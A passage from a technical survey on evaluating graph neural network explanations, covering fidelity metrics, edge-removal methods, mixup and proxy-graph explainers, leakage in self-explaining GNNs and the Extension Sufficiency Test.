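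On every dataset with known answers except Benzene, deleting random edges hurt accuracy about as much as deleting the correct ones. An explainer's failure to beat random edges on those datasets is therefore only weak evidence against it. Amara and colleagues suggest that random deletions remove a few motif edges, and that losing a few is enough to lower accuracy.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the original GNN relies on NO2 groups, and mutagenic molecules in the dataset usually contain another group that also predicts mutagenicity. After GInX-Eval deletes the NO2 groups, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the other group. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct explanation of the original GNN looks uninformative. GInX-Eval measures whether the deleted edges held information that the remaining graph lacks. This is useful for checking a dataset's supposed ground-truth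 explanations, but it is only indirect evidence about the original model.

The *F-Fidelity* paper adds that retraining can leak information about the class labels. If an explainer deletes two bonds from mutagenic molecules and six from the others, the retrained model can learn to tell the classes apart by the number of missing bonds.

The method also takes a lot of computation, and Amara and colleagues don't propose it for routine use. Testing twelve explainers at nine levels of deletion requires 108 rounds of fine-tuning for one model on one dataset.

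### The Explanation-Generalization Score

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), from February 2026, moves further from the original model. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reason that a pattern which truly causes the label should keep working when the data changes. They train a new GNN with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs of a different kind, such as heavier molecules. The score is the percentage improvement over a GNN trained without the penalty:

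EGS = 100 × (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy.

An increase from 0.80 to 0.84 gives an EGS of 5.

The study trained 11,200 models, covering four datasets, four architectures and eight explainers. When the known correct patterns guided training, the main results for one architecture showed gains of 0.01 to 10.58%. However, each result is the best of the three shifted test sets, which makes a gain more likely even if the guidance has no effect. With GIN, guidance from correct patterns sometimes made performance worse.

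Many explainers scored exactly zero on graphs with planted triangles, more because of the method's reduction step than because of the explainers themselves. Before training, this step reduces an explainer's output to its most common connected pattern, which was often a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so the method marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect.

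Like a plausibility score, EGS can give a low score to a correct explanation. If a GNN relies on a quirk of its training data, a correct explanation will highlight that quirk, and a new model trained to focus on it should perform worse on shifted data. EGS therefore suits a chemist who wants to find the cause of toxicity, but not an engineer who wants to know what a particular model is doing.

### MixupExplainer: borrowing another graph's background

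Di Mauro and colleagues point out that methods such as Robust Fidelity, F-Fidelity and GInX-Eval change how explanations are evaluated but leave the explanations unchanged. But GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also run the model on partial graphs while searching for an explanation, so distribution shift can distort the search too. To address this, MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer place the candidate explanation inside a larger graph before running the model. Unlike D4Explainer's counterfactuals, the larger graph is only a test input, and the user still receives a real subgraph.

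MixupExplainer picks another graph at random, removes that graph's own explanation and adds the candidate in its place. If A_b is the other graph's adjacency matrix and M_a and M_b are the two explanation masks, the mixed graph is

M_mix = λM_a + (A_b − λM_b).

With λ = 1, the mixed graph is the candidate explanation plus the other graph's background. When the two graphs have different nodes, the method puts the graphs side by side and joins them with a few random edges. The explainer then adjusts M_a so that the model's output on the mixed graph matches the original prediction.

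On most datasets, the mixed graphs were more like the graphs the model was trained on. On BA-2Motifs, average cosine similarity to the original graphs rose from 0.579 to 0.901. Motif-recovery scores on that dataset rose from 0.679 to 0.920 for PGExplainer and from 0.660 to 0.869 for GNNExplainer. The gains on MUTAG were smaller, from 0.843 to 0.871 and from 0.539 to 0.612 respectively.

Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing removes the distribution shift if explanations and backgrounds are independent. They often aren't independent in real molecules, because some chemical groups tend to occur together. The method also depends on M_b being right. If the explainer has not yet found the other molecule's NO2 group, that group stays in the mixed graph and can make the model predict "mutagenic" whatever the candidate contains.

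On BA-2Motifs, λ = 0.1 gave the highest motif-recovery score. At that value, a candidate edge has at most a tenth of its normal weight, and the other graph's explanation keeps at least nine-tenths of its own. The improvement is real, but these weights make it even harder to attribute to swapping one background for another.

### ProxyExplainer: generating a familiar test graph

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the independence assumption by using the background of the same graph. One autoencoder reconstructs the candidate explanation, and another generates a random variation of the rest of the graph. The method adds the two outputs to form the proxy graph and trains the autoencoders to make it resemble the original input. The proxy graph can contain edges that are not in the input, but the explanation can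 contain only input edges.

The proxy graph contains a version of the whole input, no matter how the explainer divides it. If the candidate explanation misses the NO2 group, the group is in the background, where only random variation can damage it. ProxyExplainer therefore relies on the same idea as Robust Fidelity and OAR, that evidence outside the explanation should be more likely to be damaged than evidence inside it. If the generator reproduced the background too accurately, every candidate would appear to work.

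A generator can also introduce the dataset's biases. Fang and colleagues note that Mutagenicity molecules with chlorine usually also contain NH2. A generator that has learned this may add NH2 around a chlorine atom, making the chlorine seem responsible for the prediction. They criticize earlier methods on these grounds, specifically those that generate surroundings from the explanation alone. ProxyExplainer is less prone to this bias because it starts from the real background.

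Chen and colleagues measured how much each kind of graph differed from the original molecules in its connections, clustering and overall structure. On MUTAG, the total distance was 1.032 for the known explanations and 0.317 for the proxy graphs. The table gives motif-recovery scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.977 |
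| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.845 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 | 0.811 | 0.934 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.758 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.734 | 0.906 | 0.935 |

ProxyExplainer came first on every dataset. MixupExplainer did much worse than PGExplainer on Benzene, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the independence assumption.

The same paper also reports Robust Fidelity, on which the methods barely differ. On MUTAG, robust Fid+ was 0.040 for ProxyExplainer and 0.034 for PGExplainer, whose score had a standard deviation of 0.011 between runs. Robust Fid− was 0.145 for ProxyExplainer and 0.148 for PGExplainer. Robust scores are always small, but these results are much weaker evidence that ProxyExplainer improves fidelity than the rise from 0.832 to 0.977 is that it improves plausibility.

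## Comparing fidelity tests: how the method of removal changes the result

Robust Fidelity and OAR change which edges a fidelity test removes. The result also depends on how removing an edge affects the model's computation. In a GNN that weights messages by a node's number of neighbours, an evaluator can let the model recompute the remaining weights after a removal, or can keep them fixed and block only the removed edge's message. An explanation that scores well with one method can score poorly with the other.

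### Three ways to remove an edge

Structural deletion removes an edge from the adjacency matrix, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero. When SubgraphX scores candidates, it uses a third method, which sets a neighbour's features to zero and leaves all the edges in place.

In the original worked example, all three give the same answer because the model adds up the neighbours' features. Suppose instead that the model averages its messages, and each message is the neighbour's feature plus a learned constant of 0.5. Node v then receives 2.5 from a, 1.5 from b and −0.5 from c. The average is 1.167, which gives a probability of 0.763. Here is the keep-only test for two one-edge explanations.

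| How the other two edges are removed | Only v–a kept | Only v–b kept |
|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| Message suppression | 0.697 | 0.622 |
| Feature zeroing | 0.763 | 0.697 |

After structural deletion, v has one neighbour, so the remaining message counts in full, whereas message suppression still divides it by three. With feature zeroing, b and c each keep sending the constant 0.5, which for v–a happens to reproduce the original output exactly. Structural deletion ranks v–b above v–a because v–b's output of 0.818 is closer to 0.763, while the other two methods rank v–a higher.

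Di Mauro and colleagues give two conditions under which deletion and suppression always give the same result. Adding a zero message must not change the combined message, and the weight of each message must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions because it adds up unweighted messages. A plain average fails the first because a zero message still changes the average, while GCN fails the second because it divides by the nodes' neighbour counts. GATv2 also fails the second because it normalises attention weights across each node's neighbours. On a small graph with untrained models, the largest gap in raw class score between the two methods, over all possible sets of removed edges, was 0 for GIN, 0.410 for an averaging model, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

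Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the model would predict if a bond did not exist, while suppression suits questions about the computation, such as whether the model used the message that crossed the bond. Both can expose the model to conditions absent from its training, since deletion can produce impossible molecules and suppression can produce new internal states.

Evaluators may adopt their software's removal method without noticing. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* runs the GNN once with the explanation's mask and once with one minus that mask, then counts changes in the predicted class. The library attaches the edge mask to the model and leaves the edge list unchanged, so for GCN this is message suppression. If the mask is soft, an edge with weight 0.6 has weight 0.6 in the keep-only test and 0.4 in the removal test. The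 scores then describe two weighted graphs, neither of which is the subgraph a reader would see.

### Does an explainer do better on its own kind of test?

Explainers also remove or weaken edges while they search for an explanation. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether this gives an explainer an advantage when the evaluator removes edges in the same way.

The study ranked edges by applying Integrated Gradients to a gate on each edge. The method gradually opens all the gates from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one. A gate placed before the model computes its message weights imitates structural deletion, while one placed afterward imitates message suppression. The study scored the two resulting edge rankings with both kinds of removal. Each score is the area under the curve of the drop in the model's raw output for the predicted class as the top 10%, 20% and so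 on up to 50% of edges are removed.

Let F_SM be the score of the ranking built structurally (S) and tested by message suppression (M), and name the other three combinations in the same way. The two comparisons of interest are

C_S = F_SS − F_MS

C_M = F_MM − F_SM.

If both are positive, each ranking wins on its own kind of test.

The experiment covered nine datasets, with 40 trained models for each pairing of dataset and architecture (ten random seeds at each of four depths) and up to 50 test graphs per model. GIN served as a control because the two kinds of removal should give the same result on it, and they agreed to within 0.00001. Eleven of the GCN and GATv2 pairings had classifiers good enough to analyse. In nine of those 11, each ranking did best on its own kind of test. The table shows five of the 11.

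| Dataset and architecture | C_S | C_M |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

The last two rows are the exceptions, because in both the ranking built by message suppression had the higher average score on both tests. For BA-2Motifs, the sum C_S + C_M was 0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four, so the average hides opposite effects.

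A published comparison can therefore favour an explainer just because the evaluator removes edges the way the explainer does. This may have happened in the 2021 comparison in which SubgraphX usually beat GNNExplainer, because it used feature zeroing, SubgraphX's own method. Di Mauro and colleagues compared the two using structural deletion, with the same number of edges for each. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed more predictions in seven of nine pairings, and the other two showed no clear difference. The studies also trained different models, and Di Mauro's team treats its comparison as exploratory, so the removal method may not fully explain the reversal.

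The advantage was less consistent for GNNExplainer itself. When one version was built with each removal method, both versions won on the test that used their own method in only four of 11 pairings. This was partly because GNNExplainer often returned weakly related rankings when restarted on the same graph, and running it for up to 1,600 steps in a separate trial did not make them stable. But even with the ranking held fixed, switching the removal method changed its score in seven of the 11 pairings, raising it in five and lowering it in two.

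The results also depended on the choice of output and the unit of removal. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's ranking scored higher with suppression than with deletion when the output was the raw class score, but lower when it was the probability. Software stores a chemical bond as two directed edges, one for each direction of message, and the main experiment ranked and removed these separately, so a "removed" bond could still carry messages one way. When the study treated the two directions as one unit, each ranking scored best on its own test in all 11 pairings.

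Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting every fidelity score with the removal method, the output measured, the target class and the unit removed. If the question does not determine which removal method to use, they recommend running both. They also caution that a larger area shows only that the output is sensitive to that kind of removal, not that the explanation is better.

### A common template for the metrics

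The removal method is one of several settings that differ between fidelity metrics. Azzolin and colleagues write the metrics in a common form:

sufficiency = average of d(p(G), p(G′)) over graphs G′ with changes outside the explanation

necessity = average of d(p(G), p(G′)) over graphs G′ with changes inside the explanation.

Here p(G) is the full list of class probabilities and d measures the difference between two such lists. A metric is then a choice of d and a choice of which altered graphs to test, and how often. These are four versions of sufficiency:

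| Metric | Change outside the explanation | Difference measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Delete everything | Predicted class's probability |
| Robust Fid− | Delete a random part | Predicted class's probability |
| Unfaithfulness | Set all features to zero | Probabilities of all classes (KL divergence) |
| Probability of sufficiency | Multiply by the explanation's weights | Whether the predicted class stays the same |

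The choice of d can matter when there are more than two classes. If the probabilities change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, Fid− is zero because the probability of the first class is unchanged. A metric that covers all the classes is nonzero because the other two probabilities have swapped.

The choice of altered graphs can matter much more. Azzolin and colleagues prove that two metrics' scores for the same explanation can differ by the full range of the scale. Suppose an explanation has a perfect sufficiency score on one set of altered graphs. If another graph contains the explanation but gets a completely different prediction, a metric based only on that graph would give the explanation the worst possible score. The argument for necessity is similar.

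In this proof, the second metric can be computed on the most damaging graph available, so the proof does not show that commonly used metrics disagree that badly. But those metrics do test very different graphs. If 20 edges lie outside an explanation, Fid− tests the graph with all 20 removed. Robust Fid− keeps each of those edges with probability 0.9, so it would produce that graph about once in 10²⁰ draws.

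Azzolin and colleagues measured sufficiency for three GNNs that select a subgraph and then predict from it. One version of the metric could delete random edges and also replace the rest of the graph with material from another graph, while the other only deleted edges. The table shows scores out of 100 (higher is better) on Motif2, a dataset of planted motifs. The shifted graphs attach the same motifs to an unfamiliar type of base graph.

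| Test graphs | Model | Replacement and deletion | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training graphs | LECI | 81 | 82 |
| | GSAT | 78 | 84 |
| | CIGA | 65 | 73 |
| Shifted | LECI | 83 | 88 |
| | GSAT | 76 | 79 |
| | CIGA | 85 | 86 |

On familiar graphs, LECI ranks first under one perturbation and GSAT under the other. On shifted graphs, CIGA and LECI swap ranks. These reversals could be due to chance, since the gaps are only two or three points and the standard deviations over five runs range from 1 to 9 points. On two other datasets, changing the perturbation did not change the ranking. The scores changed more than the rankings did. CIGA's rose from 55 to 70 on one set of shifted graphs, so a sufficiency score is hard to interpret without knowing which perturbation produced it.

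### Why Fid+ overlooks irrelevant edges

Some metrics also fail to measure what their users want. An explanation padded with irrelevant edges ought to get a worse necessity score, and Azzolin and colleagues show with a simple line of nodes that Fid+ does not penalize the padding:

u₁ ← u₂ ← u₃ ← … ← uₙ

Suppose a one-layer GNN makes a prediction about u₁, the end node of a line graph. In one layer, u₁ can receive a message only from its neighbor u₂, so the edge between them is the only relevant one. One explanation contains just that edge, and another contains the entire line. Deleting either explanation leaves u₁ with only its own features, so both get the same Fid+.

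Robust Fid+ has the same weakness. It deletes each edge of the explanation independently, for example with probability 0.1. The relevant edge then has a 10% chance of being deleted, whether the explanation contains one edge or 100.

The proposed correction deletes a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation. If b is 1, it always deletes the relevant edge from a one-edge explanation but has only a 10% chance of deleting it from a ten-edge explanation, so padding an explanation with irrelevant edges lowers its score.

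The number b can't grow with the explanation, or the padding would again make no difference. It also can't grow with the individual graph, because the same explanation would then score differently in different graphs. For example, if an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and b is 10% of the graph's edges, then in a graph with ten edges the test deletes one of the two, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so the relevant edge is always removed. Azzolin and colleagues avoid this by setting b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

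They tried both scores on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first with the top 30% of edges and then with the top 90%. Robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21, so the larger, padded explanation scored slightly better. The corrected necessity score fell from 54 to 34. Only the direction of change is comparable, because the two scores remove different amounts. Robust Fid+ deleted 30% of the explanation, which is about 9% of the graph for the smaller explanation and 27% for the larger. The corrected score deleted about 30% of an average graph each time.

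Many studies compare explanations of equal size, which reduces the problem because each irrelevant edge then takes the place of one that might have been relevant. Such comparisons do not help in deciding how large an explanation should be.

### When the only faithful explanation is the whole computation graph

Azzolin and colleagues prove that strict faithfulness, a complete test of faithfulness, is useless for a large class of models. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output (strict sufficiency) and every change inside it does (strict necessity).

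The class consists of injective GNNs. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so in an injective GNN any change to the edges or features of the computation graph changes the output probabilities at least slightly. Researchers value this property because it helps a GNN tell similar graphs apart. The model in the original worked example is not injective, because neighbours with features 2, 1 and −1 give the same sum as a single neighbour with feature 2.

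If an explanation omits any part of the computation graph, injectivity guarantees that altering that part will change the output, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. If the explanation is exactly the computation graph, nothing outside it can affect the prediction, and every change inside it changes the output. The computation graph is therefore the only strictly faithful explanation. For a prediction about one node, it contains everything within the network's reach of that node, and for a prediction about a whole graph, it is the whole graph.

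Such an explanation gives no information about what the model has learned. Two injective GNNs with the same number of layers would have identical strictly faithful explanations for the same molecule, even if one were trained to predict toxicity and the other solubility.

The proof assumes two classes and covers only changes that add nothing to the graph. If the test also allows additions, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because an added pattern could always force the other prediction. The result also depends on counting every change in probability, however small, so it does not apply to the label version of the scores. Azzolin and colleagues themselves cite doubts about whether a trained GNN can be injective.

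They respond to the problem by giving up strictness and looking for an explanation that is faithful enough and smaller than the computation graph. The original worked example, where any set of edges may be deleted, shows what this can achieve. Under the strict standard, no explanation qualifies. Any explanation that omits an edge fails on sufficiency, because deleting that edge alone changes the output. The full set of three edges fails on necessity, because deleting v–b and v–c together does not change the output.

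If we ignore changes in probability below 0.1, only the explanation consisting of v–a and v–b passes. Deleting v–c changes the output by only 0.072, while deleting v–a, v–b or both changes it by at least 0.150. This explanation is informative because it identifies the two most influential neighbours. But the result depends on the tolerance. At 0.05, the effect of v–c would count and this explanation would fail.

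### Combining Fid+ and Fid− in one score

*GraphFramEx* recommends a single number for comparing explainers, the characterization score. It is a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

characterization = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊/Fid+ + w₋/(1 − Fid−)),

where the weights w₊ and w₋ add up to 1. With equal weights, this becomes

2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so an explanation with poor necessity scores low even if its sufficiency is excellent. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer has a Fid− of 0.023 and a Fid+ of 0.113, which give a characterization score of 0.20. The ordinary average of 0.977 (1 − Fid−) and 0.113 would be 0.55.

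The characterization score also distinguishes cases that have the same value under EiG-Search's measure, Fid+ − Fid−. That difference is zero when Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.5 and when they are both 0.1, but the characterization score is 0.50 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

The characterization score can still be misleading because it is calculated from Fid+ and Fid− values averaged over many predictions. Suppose half of an explainer's outputs are sufficient but unnecessary, and the other half are necessary but insufficient. The average Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.5, so the characterization score is 0.5 even though no explanation passes both tests. Reporting the share of explanations that pass both would reveal this.

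The formula also has no term for the explanation's size. In the original worked example, v–a and the full set of three edges both score 0.55. *GraphFramEx* therefore gives every explainer the same maximum number of edges, on the grounds that people can understand only a limited number, however large the graph is. It also uses the label versions of Fid+ and Fid−, which stay between 0 and 1. The probability versions can be negative, and the harmonic mean of a negative and a positive number has no useful interpretation.

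### What a fidelity report has to disclose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the metrics disagree because a subgraph alone does not specify what is being claimed about the model. A selected set of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and these claims need different tests. Shanklin et al. recommend justifying, for the use at hand, which altered inputs to test, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results, rather than looking for the one correct metric.

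A third possible claim is that an explanation predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) test in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. In the original worked example, v–a has a perfect Fid− but fails this test, because lowering b's feature from 1 to 0.9 lowers the model's output from 0.881 to 0.870 but doesn't change the output on v–a alone. Wang and colleagues found existing subgraph explanations unfaithful by this measure, and their own method, which optimizes it, did far better.

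The intended use of an explanation can settle some choices about how to test it. Azzolin and colleagues suggest strict tests for high-stakes decisions and looser ones where nobody is likely to manipulate the input. They add that a bank certifying its own explanations should have to disclose the test settings, since it could choose ones that make the explanations look faithful. The law may leave many of these choices open. Shanklin and colleagues note that US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, but that the rules don't require a particular method for selecting those reasons.

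Taken together, the recommendations and the failures above suggest that a report of fidelity should state:

- **The formula**, including which part of the graph the model receives and whether the score keeps its sign.
- **The removal method**, and for random removal, how many edges go and how many draws the average covers.
- **The unit removed**: nodes, undirected edges or single directions of an edge.
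- **The output and target**: raw score, probability or label, and whether the reference is the model's prediction or the true label.
- **The explanation itself**: hard or soft mask, the rule that turned weights into a subgraph, and the resulting size.
- **The variation** between training runs and between repeated runs of the explainer.

Fidelity results should also include a random baseline, because deleting almost any edges can lower a model's confidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) build one into their "pertinence" score. They delete edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes or they have deleted 100 edges, and they delete the same number in several random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than a random order has.

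A perfect ranking can have a pertinence below 1. For example, if there are ten edges and deleting the top-ranked one changes the prediction, a random order will tie with that ranking whenever it starts with the same edge. This happens 10% of the time, so the pertinence is 0.9. Across about two million explanations from eight explainers, Nerini and colleagues found that several widely used methods were highly stable from run to run but had very low pertinence. Getting the same subgraph from repeated runs of such an explainer is therefore no evidence that the model relies on that subgraph.

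## Self-explaining models whose real subgraphs do not explain

Most of the explainers covered so far work on a GNN that someone has already trained, so it takes a separate test to find out whether the explanation matches the computation. A self-explaining GNN makes the explanation part of the computation. It has two parts, which train together. An extractor e receives the whole graph G and selects a subgraph R, and a classifier g makes the prediction from R:

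R = e(G), f(G) = g(R).

R is a real subgraph, and if the classifier receives only R, the rest of the graph seems unable to affect the prediction. The explanation would then be sufficient by construction.

That reasoning has two gaps. In most published models, the classifier receives more than R. Even when it receives only R, the extractor selects R using the whole graph, so the choice of R can carry information that R itself does not contain.

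### How the rest of the graph leaks in

In their 2025 paper on faithfulness metrics, Azzolin and colleagues identify four ways for information from the complement to reach the classifier.

Soft weights let the classifier use edges and nodes that the explanation leaves out. Most extractors give every edge or node a weight between 0 and 1. The explanation shows only those above a threshold, but the classifier receives all of them. Forty edges with a weight of 0.05 each can carry as much as two full edges, although none of them appears in the explanation. GSAT is an extreme case because its penalty pulls weights towards a baseline r instead of towards zero. With r = 0.7, an edge that GSAT treats as irrelevant still passes on about 70% of its message.

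Messages from outside R can also reach the classifier through its input, because some classifiers receive the vectors that the extractor has computed instead of the original node features. In the original worked example, node v's vector after one layer is 2, the sum of its neighbours' features, so an explanation containing v and none of its edges would still produce the full 0.881.

The pooling step can also undo the selection. If the explanation is a three-atom NO2 group in a 30-atom molecule, and the model averages the final vectors of all the atoms, 27 of the 30 vectors come from outside the explanation. Virtual nodes have a similar effect.

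Each leak has an obvious fix: giving the classifier the original features, setting the weights outside R to exactly zero, weighting each node's vector by its importance when pooling, and allowing messages only along real edges. Azzolin and colleagues added these fixes to models that lacked them. The table shows accuracy followed by faithfulness, both out of 100. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score. RAGE is another self-explaining GNN.

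| Dataset | GSAT | GSAT, weighted pooling | GSAT, hard scores | RAGE | RAGE, hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaMS | 100 / 35 | 100 / 35 | 98 / 21 | 96 / 33 | 97 / 46 |
| Motif2 | 92 / 61 | 92 / 63 | 53 / 24 | 83 / 64 | 85 / 65 |
| Motif-Size | 90 / 60 | 90 / 65 | 54 / 22 | 74 / 63 | 78 / 65 |
| BBBP | 79 / 27 | 80 / 33 | 71 / 31 | 82 / 33 | 84 / 46 |

Weighted pooling helped GSAT slightly. With hard scores, GSAT failed on the two motif datasets. Its accuracy was about 50% even on the training graphs, so it had not learned the task at all. The likely reason is that gradient descent works poorly with exact zeros, which is also why PGExplainer uses soft weights. Hard scores worked well in RAGE, whose faithfulness rose from 33 to 46 on two datasets.

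The fixes were just as uneven on models built to generalize to shifted data. On a set of coloured digits, combining weighted pooling, hard scores and local messages raised LECI's accuracy from 26% to 75% and its faithfulness from 48 to 61. Giving CIGA's classifier the original features raised faithfulness from 38 to 49 on Motif2, but on LBAPcore it cut faithfulness from 33 to 3 and accuracy from 69% to 49%. A standard GNN did about as well on LBAPcore as the models that select a subgraph, so the graphs in that dataset may have no small subgraph worth selecting.

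Azzolin and colleagues add that stopping every leak would not be enough, because a change outside R can make the extractor select a different subgraph. The prediction can then change even though the classifier uses only what it receives.

When a self-explaining GNN receives its own weighted explanation as input, it can return different weights. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* traces this to the soft weights, which alter the messages that the extractor uses to score each edge. On BA-2Motifs, the changes fell mostly on edges outside the planted motif. The paper proposes running the extractor twice and lowering the weight of any edge whose weight changed. For example, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 might end at 0.45, below a stable edge with a weight of 0.6. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable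 GNNs*, instead fine-tune the model to reproduce its own explanations, arguing that faithfulness and self-consistency are closely tied.

### An answer hidden in the choice of node

An explanation can be self-consistent and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones and negative otherwise.

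Green and violet say nothing about the label, because every graph has one of each. But a self-explaining GNN can classify every graph correctly like this:

1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node if there are not.
2. The classifier returns "positive" when it receives the violet node and "negative" when it receives the green one.

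For a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, the explanation is the green node. This node is a real subgraph of the input, and the classifier used nothing else. A reader would conclude that green nodes are related to the negative class. Swapping the roles of green and violet would give an equally accurate model with the opposite explanations.

The green node does not explain why the model put this graph in the negative class, because the extractor determined the class by comparing two counts that the explanation leaves out. One could still defend the node as a faithful explanation of the classifier.

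### Why the training loss allows it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this behaviour can be optimal under the losses that several self-explaining GNNs minimize. The theorem assumes that:

- the label is a fixed function of the graph, with no noise;
- there is one marker node for each class, and every graph contains all the markers;
- the extractor is hard, meaning that it gives each node either the maximum score or the method's minimum;
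- the explanation contains at least one node.

An extractor that selects the marker for the correct class, paired with a classifier that maps each marker to its class, then achieves the lowest possible expected loss. This result applies to GSAT, SMGNN, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin.

The argument is easiest to follow for SMGNN, whose loss is

classification loss + λ × (nodes selected / nodes in the graph) + a penalty on scores between 0 and 1.

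The classification loss is zero because every prediction is correct and fully confident. The last term is zero because the scores are hard. Only the size term remains, and it is smallest when the explanation has one node. In a graph with 40 red and blue nodes, with λ set to 0.4, a value that Azzolin and colleagues used for RBGV, selecting one marker adds 0.4/42, or about 0.01, to the loss. Selecting all the red and blue nodes, which the label depends on, adds 0.38.

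The proof for GSAT also relies on a leak. Nodes outside the explanation keep the baseline score r, so both markers reach the classifier. The classifier has to compare their scores to tell which one the extractor selected.

Real data often contains markers, such as the background pixels in most images or the punctuation in most sentences. Azzolin and colleagues also extend the result to larger subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. A model incurs no greater penalty for selecting uninformative subgraphs than for selecting the true explanation, as long as the uninformative ones are no larger.

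The theorem shows only that such a solution is among the best, and training may find a different one. On RBGV, selecting one red node for negative graphs and one blue node for positive ones gives the same loss.

The earlier paper *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion because it made a stronger assumption, that the classifier gives the correct label for whatever subgraph it receives. A subgraph consisting of one violet node has no more blue nodes than red ones, so such a classifier would label it negative, and the extractor could not use it to signal "positive". Under this assumption, the best explanation is the smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole graph. If the label depends on whether the graph contains a motif, this is what a reader would want, since any larger part of the graph that includes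 the motif has the same label. But the usual training does not enforce the assumption, because the classifier receives only the subgraphs that its own extractor selects.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The green node also passes the standard tests. When the model receives it alone, there are no red or blue nodes, so the counts are tied, the prediction stays negative and Fid− is perfect. Without the green node, the classifier has no marker and gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the node looks necessary. Robust Fidelity deletes only edges, which never changes the number of red or blue nodes. Rerunning the extractor on its own explanation also returns the green node.

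What exposes it is a partial deletion. If the test keeps the green node, both blue nodes and one of the three red ones, blue outnumbers red and the prediction changes. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper, covers every graph between the explanation and the input:

EST(R, G) = the largest value of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where d measures the difference between two outputs. In the original worked example, v–a has a perfect Fid−. Its EST is 0.150, because keeping v–a and v–c while dropping v–b lowers the output from 0.881 to 0.731. Taking the largest change, where most metrics take an average, prevents many harmless deletions from hiding one that matters.

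A developer can also deliberately train a model to give uninformative explanations, with little or no loss of accuracy, which could conceal the model's use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues used such models as a benchmark because their explanations are known to be unfaithful. Each test could try up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any of them changed the predicted class or left the model close to undecided. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations that each test rejected for SMGNN. "Swap" replaces the complement with material from another graph of the same class.

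| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Digit images | 88 | 58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 59 | 5 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
| Tweets | 8 | 44 | 4 | 14 | 54 |

EST is the only test in the table that always performs close to the best one. Each of the others rejects fewer than one in seven explanations on at least one dataset.

A test that rejected everything would also do well here, so Azzolin and colleagues also counted rejections for models whose explanations contained everything relevant, such as all the blue nodes in a positive RBGV graph. EST rejected 1% of these explanations on RBGV and 1 to 7% on the digits. The swap test rejected 76 to 93% on RBGV and 35 to 86% on the digits, so its 99% rejection rate on Mutagenicity is not good evidence that it can distinguish the two kinds of explanation.

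### What EST can miss

Half of the unfaithful RBGV explanations still passed EST. Trying every graph between R and G is possible only for tiny inputs, so the published algorithm samples them. It keeps each node outside R with probability 0.5, then does the same for each remaining edge outside R.

This works better when the numbers of red and blue nodes are close. If the explanation is the green node and the model compares the counts exactly, a random draw from a graph with six red nodes and four blue ones keeps more blue than red about 17% of the time, so 50 draws will almost certainly reveal that the explanation is unfaithful. With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, the chance is about one in 700,000 per draw, so 50 draws will almost never reveal it. In a test on GSAT, more draws raised EST's rejection rate on RBGV to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

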